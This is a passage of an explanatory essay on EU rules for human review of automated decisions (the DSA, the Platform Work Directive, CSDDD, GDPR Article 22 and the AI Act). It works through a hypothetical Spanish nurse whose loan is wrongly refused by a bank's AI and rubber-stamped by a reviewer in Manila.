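The Commission has proposed changes to Article 22 that would make it easier to automate decisions needed for a contract, even where a person could make them. The changes were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

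### Complaints to online platforms

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has a weaker rule on who oversees decisions but covers far more of them. A platform can let software remove a post, but if the user complains through the platform's own procedure, the platform must decide the complaint under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff", not solely by automated means. The shopkeeper whose page a moderator removed could insist on some human involvement in the appeal, though that person might supervise thousands of complaints without reading the shopkeeper's. Small companies are exempt from this rule.

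A human reviewer also needs enough information to judge an appeal. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram didn't let users properly explain or support their appeals. If that is right, even a well-qualified reviewer would see little more than the first moderator did.

Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also report on their moderators twice a year. The reports must include the number of moderators for each official EU language, their qualifications and language skills, and the training and support they receive. Meta's report on Facebook for the first half of 2025 lists 3,045 reviewers for Spanish and one for Maltese.

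One person working 40 hours a week covers less than a quarter of the week's 168 hours, so most of the time nobody was reviewing posts in Maltese. Meta can fairly reply that reviewers don't need Maltese to judge a nude picture, but a threat written in Maltese over a weekend might not be reviewed until Monday.

The Spanish figure is harder to interpret because most of Latin America also speaks Spanish. Some of the 3,045 moderators may spend most of their time on posts from Mexico. The law doesn't require platforms to report where moderators work, which company employs them, what they earn or how long they have for each post. A platform could move all its Spanish-language moderators from Barcelona to Bogotá without changing the number. If platforms also had to report moderators' countries and employers, outsiders could compare accuracy between sites, at least for languages with many reviewers.

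Users can claim compensation from a platform that breaks the Digital Services Act. A wrong decision isn't in itself a breach, since careful moderators make mistakes too. The shopkeeper would need to show something more, such as that only software had examined the complaint, and prove that this caused the lost sales.

### Laws about the workers

The Platform Work Directive protects people who find paid work through digital labour platforms. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to turn it into national law. The directive covers platforms that organise work through automated monitoring or decision-making, whether the work is delivering food or labelling pictures at home. A worker whom a platform directs and controls is presumed to be its employee unless the platform proves otherwise.

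The EU's Platform Work Directive applies only to work done in the EU, wherever the platform has its headquarters. It protects a worker labelling images in Valencia for an American platform, but not one doing the same task for the same platform in Nairobi, even if the pictures come from Valencia. Moderators on ordinary employment contracts in an outsourcing firm's European office mostly fall outside the directive too, but they already have employees' rights.

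The directive also protects overseers better than the AI Act does. Platforms must give the people who oversee their automated systems the power to override decisions, and must not dismiss or punish them for using it. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, which should prevent the automatic deactivations that Uber was fined for. Article 26 of the AI Act requires that overseers have "authority" but does not explicitly protect a reviewer who uses it. Adding that protection would help a reviewer in Manila more than another hour of training would, though European authorities might struggle to enforce it there.

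The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive covers workers outside Europe. It requires very large companies to look for human rights abuses in their own operations and among their suppliers, and to prevent or end them. An outsourcing firm that moderates posts for a platform would normally count as a supplier.

As adopted in 2024, the directive covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million. In February 2026, the EU raised these thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion. Companies from outside the EU are covered if their EU turnover exceeds €1.5 billion, as Meta's easily does. They must comply from July 2029, and the maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

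The revision also removed the EU-wide right to sue. Under the 2024 version, a worker harmed by a company's failure to carry out these checks could have claimed compensation in any EU country under common rules. Such claims now depend on each country's liability law. A court in Europe would often apply the law of the place where the harm happened, so a moderator from Nairobi who sued in Europe might have to argue the case under Kenyan law. Suing in Europe would still avoid the jurisdiction dispute that has delayed the cases against Meta, provided the defendant has its seat in the EU.

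Companies objected that the original directive would create too much paperwork for them and their suppliers, and the revision lets them start from information that is reasonably available. Little may be available about data work, because contractors and their staff sign secrecy agreements. The directive protects workers but offers nothing to people harmed by a worker's mistake.

### A loan refused in 20 seconds

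Suppose a nurse in Seville applies to a Spanish bank for an unsecured loan of €10,000. She receives 14 salary payments of €1,800 a year, as many Spanish employees do, for a total of €25,200. The bank's AI system assumes 12 payments, calculates her income as €21,600 and recommends refusal because the minimum income is €24,000. A reviewer in Manila, who works for an outsourcing firm, has 20 seconds to look at the file and clicks "confirm".

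No European law sets a minimum time for a review. Twenty seconds may be enough to check a refusal if the applicant is 16 years old, but it is not enough to open a payslip and recalculate a year's income. At that pace, a reviewer would check 1,440 refusals in an eight-hour shift. If 3 per cent of them were wrong, there would be about 43 mistakes, and a reviewer who found two would be catching about one in twenty.

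The reviewer's location isn't necessarily the problem. Employers in the Philippines have to pay a thirteenth month's salary, so a reviewer in Manila might be quicker than one in London to suspect that 12 is the wrong number. The reviewer would still need access to the payslip, time to read it and the freedom to reverse the refusal.

The nurse has several ways to find out what happened, all of them through the bank.

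| Route | What she can get | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR access request | Her data, including the income figure, and the names of companies that received it | Now |
| GDPR Article 22 | An explanation of the automated decision, and a person to reconsider it | Now, if the check in Manila was only a formality |
| Consumer credit rules | An explanation, and a human review of the refusal | From 20 November 2026, once they are in Spanish law |
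| AI Act Article 86 | An explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Only where other EU law gives no such right |

The access request is a good place to start, since it would show her the €21,600 figure, which she could then have the bank correct. The bank should also disclose that it sent her file to the Philippines. It probably wouldn't have to name the reviewer, because the Court of Justice has held that people generally can't demand the names of employees who looked at their data.

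If a bank refuses to explain an applicant's credit score, the Court of Justice's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* helps the applicant. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, describes the case. Software judged an Austrian woman too unreliable for a phone contract, and the company cited trade secrets when she asked why. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles behind the result. The bank would likewise have to explain how it used the applicant's income, but it wouldn't have to hand over its code.

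That right depends on the decision being automated. If the bank admits that the reviewer only confirmed the software's answer, Article 22 applies. To claim otherwise, it has to show how the reviewer made a real decision in 20 seconds. The nurse doesn't have to know about the 20 seconds in advance, because in the Uber case the appeal court expected the company to explain what its people had done. But she should expressly dispute the bank's account, which the Uber drivers had failed to do in 2021.

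This argument doesn't arise under the consumer credit rules, because they apply whenever a credit check involves automated processing, even if a person makes the final decision. The rules come from a 2023 directive, so the applicant can rely on them against a private bank only through Spanish law. They entitle her to a review but don't forbid the bank from sending the file back to Manila, where the review might again take only 20 seconds.

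Article 86 of the AI Act may add little. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and AlgoSoc similarly says it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR. It could help a loan applicant if a person really made the decision to refuse, using AI advice, and the credit rules don't cover the loan. Its starting date is also uncertain. The EU didn't postpone Article 86, so on paper it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them don't apply until December 2027, so the bank could argue that Article 86 doesn't cover any systems yet.

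She can complain for free to Spain's data protection authority, which can demand the bank's records and fine it. After December 2027 she could also complain to the authority that enforces the AI Act, arguing that the reviewer lacked the necessary training or authority. By then the bank should have given that authority a description of its human oversight, because Article 27 requires lenders that use AI for credit scoring to assess its effects on people's rights. These complaints might lead the bank to change its process, but any fine would go to the state.

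To get money for herself, she would have to sue. If she borrowed the €10,000 elsewhere over four years at 12 per cent instead of 7, she would pay about €1,150 in extra interest. Under the GDPR she could claim that, and possibly something for distress, if she proved that the bank broke the law and that a lawful decision would have got her the cheaper loan. The second point would be hard to prove, since a bank can turn down a customer who meets its minimum income. Few people would go to court over €1,150 without help from a consumer organisation.

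The bank is the obvious defendant because it decided how to use her data. The outsourcing firm would be liable only if it broke its own duties under the GDPR or ignored the bank's instructions. If the bank had set the 20-second limit, the firm did what the contract required. The reviewer would owe her nothing under the GDPR. The AI Act gives her no right to compensation. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to software placed on the market after 8 December 2026, don't cover purely financial losses like hers.

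She is better placed than most people in the earlier cases because she knows the bank's name, the bank is in her own country, and it can't pass its duties to a contractor. But she lacks evidence, since the bank and the outsourcing firm hold the record of how long the reviewer looked and what was on the screen.

### Whether oversight rules give false comfort

Some critics think laws like Article 14 make people feel safer than they are. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the EU relies on oversight to reduce risks without evidence that it works. The experiments on automation bias with annotators and with doctors in Pakistan give the objection some support.

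The more serious worry is that having human reviewers may make a company less likely to fix its software. A bank whose software wrongly refuses 3 per cent of applicants ought to fix it, but may delay if it can tell its regulator that a person confirms every refusal. Customers who hear that a person checked the decision may not appeal, and the bank can easily blame the reviewer for mistakes. On this view, the EU would do better to require more accurate software and ban some uses altogether.

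Defenders can reply that the Act also bans some practices outright and sets separate requirements for accuracy, data quality and risk management. Under Article 14, oversight is aimed particularly at risks that remain after a company has met those requirements. A reviewer can also notice things the software's designers did not anticipate, such as a salary paid in 14 payments. Without the reviewer, the nurse would still get the same wrong refusal, and nobody would have a chance to notice the error before it reached her.

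The Uber judgment also counts against the critics, because the court examined what the reviewers had done, not just their job description. But the case involved four drivers who were able to sue, and the judgment came more than two years after they first went to court. Most people who receive a refusal never sue, so whether the critics are right depends mainly on whether regulators test oversight before anyone complains.

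AESIA recommends testing human reviewers with planted errors. If reviewers catch most of them, critics of human review are wrong about that system, but if they catch only one in twenty, the bank shouldn't be allowed to count the review as a safeguard, wherever the reviewers work. The Commission's AI Office has to write the questionnaire that lenders will complete for their Article 27 assessments, and it could ask what share of planted errors reviewers caught, how long they had for each file, and who employs them and where.
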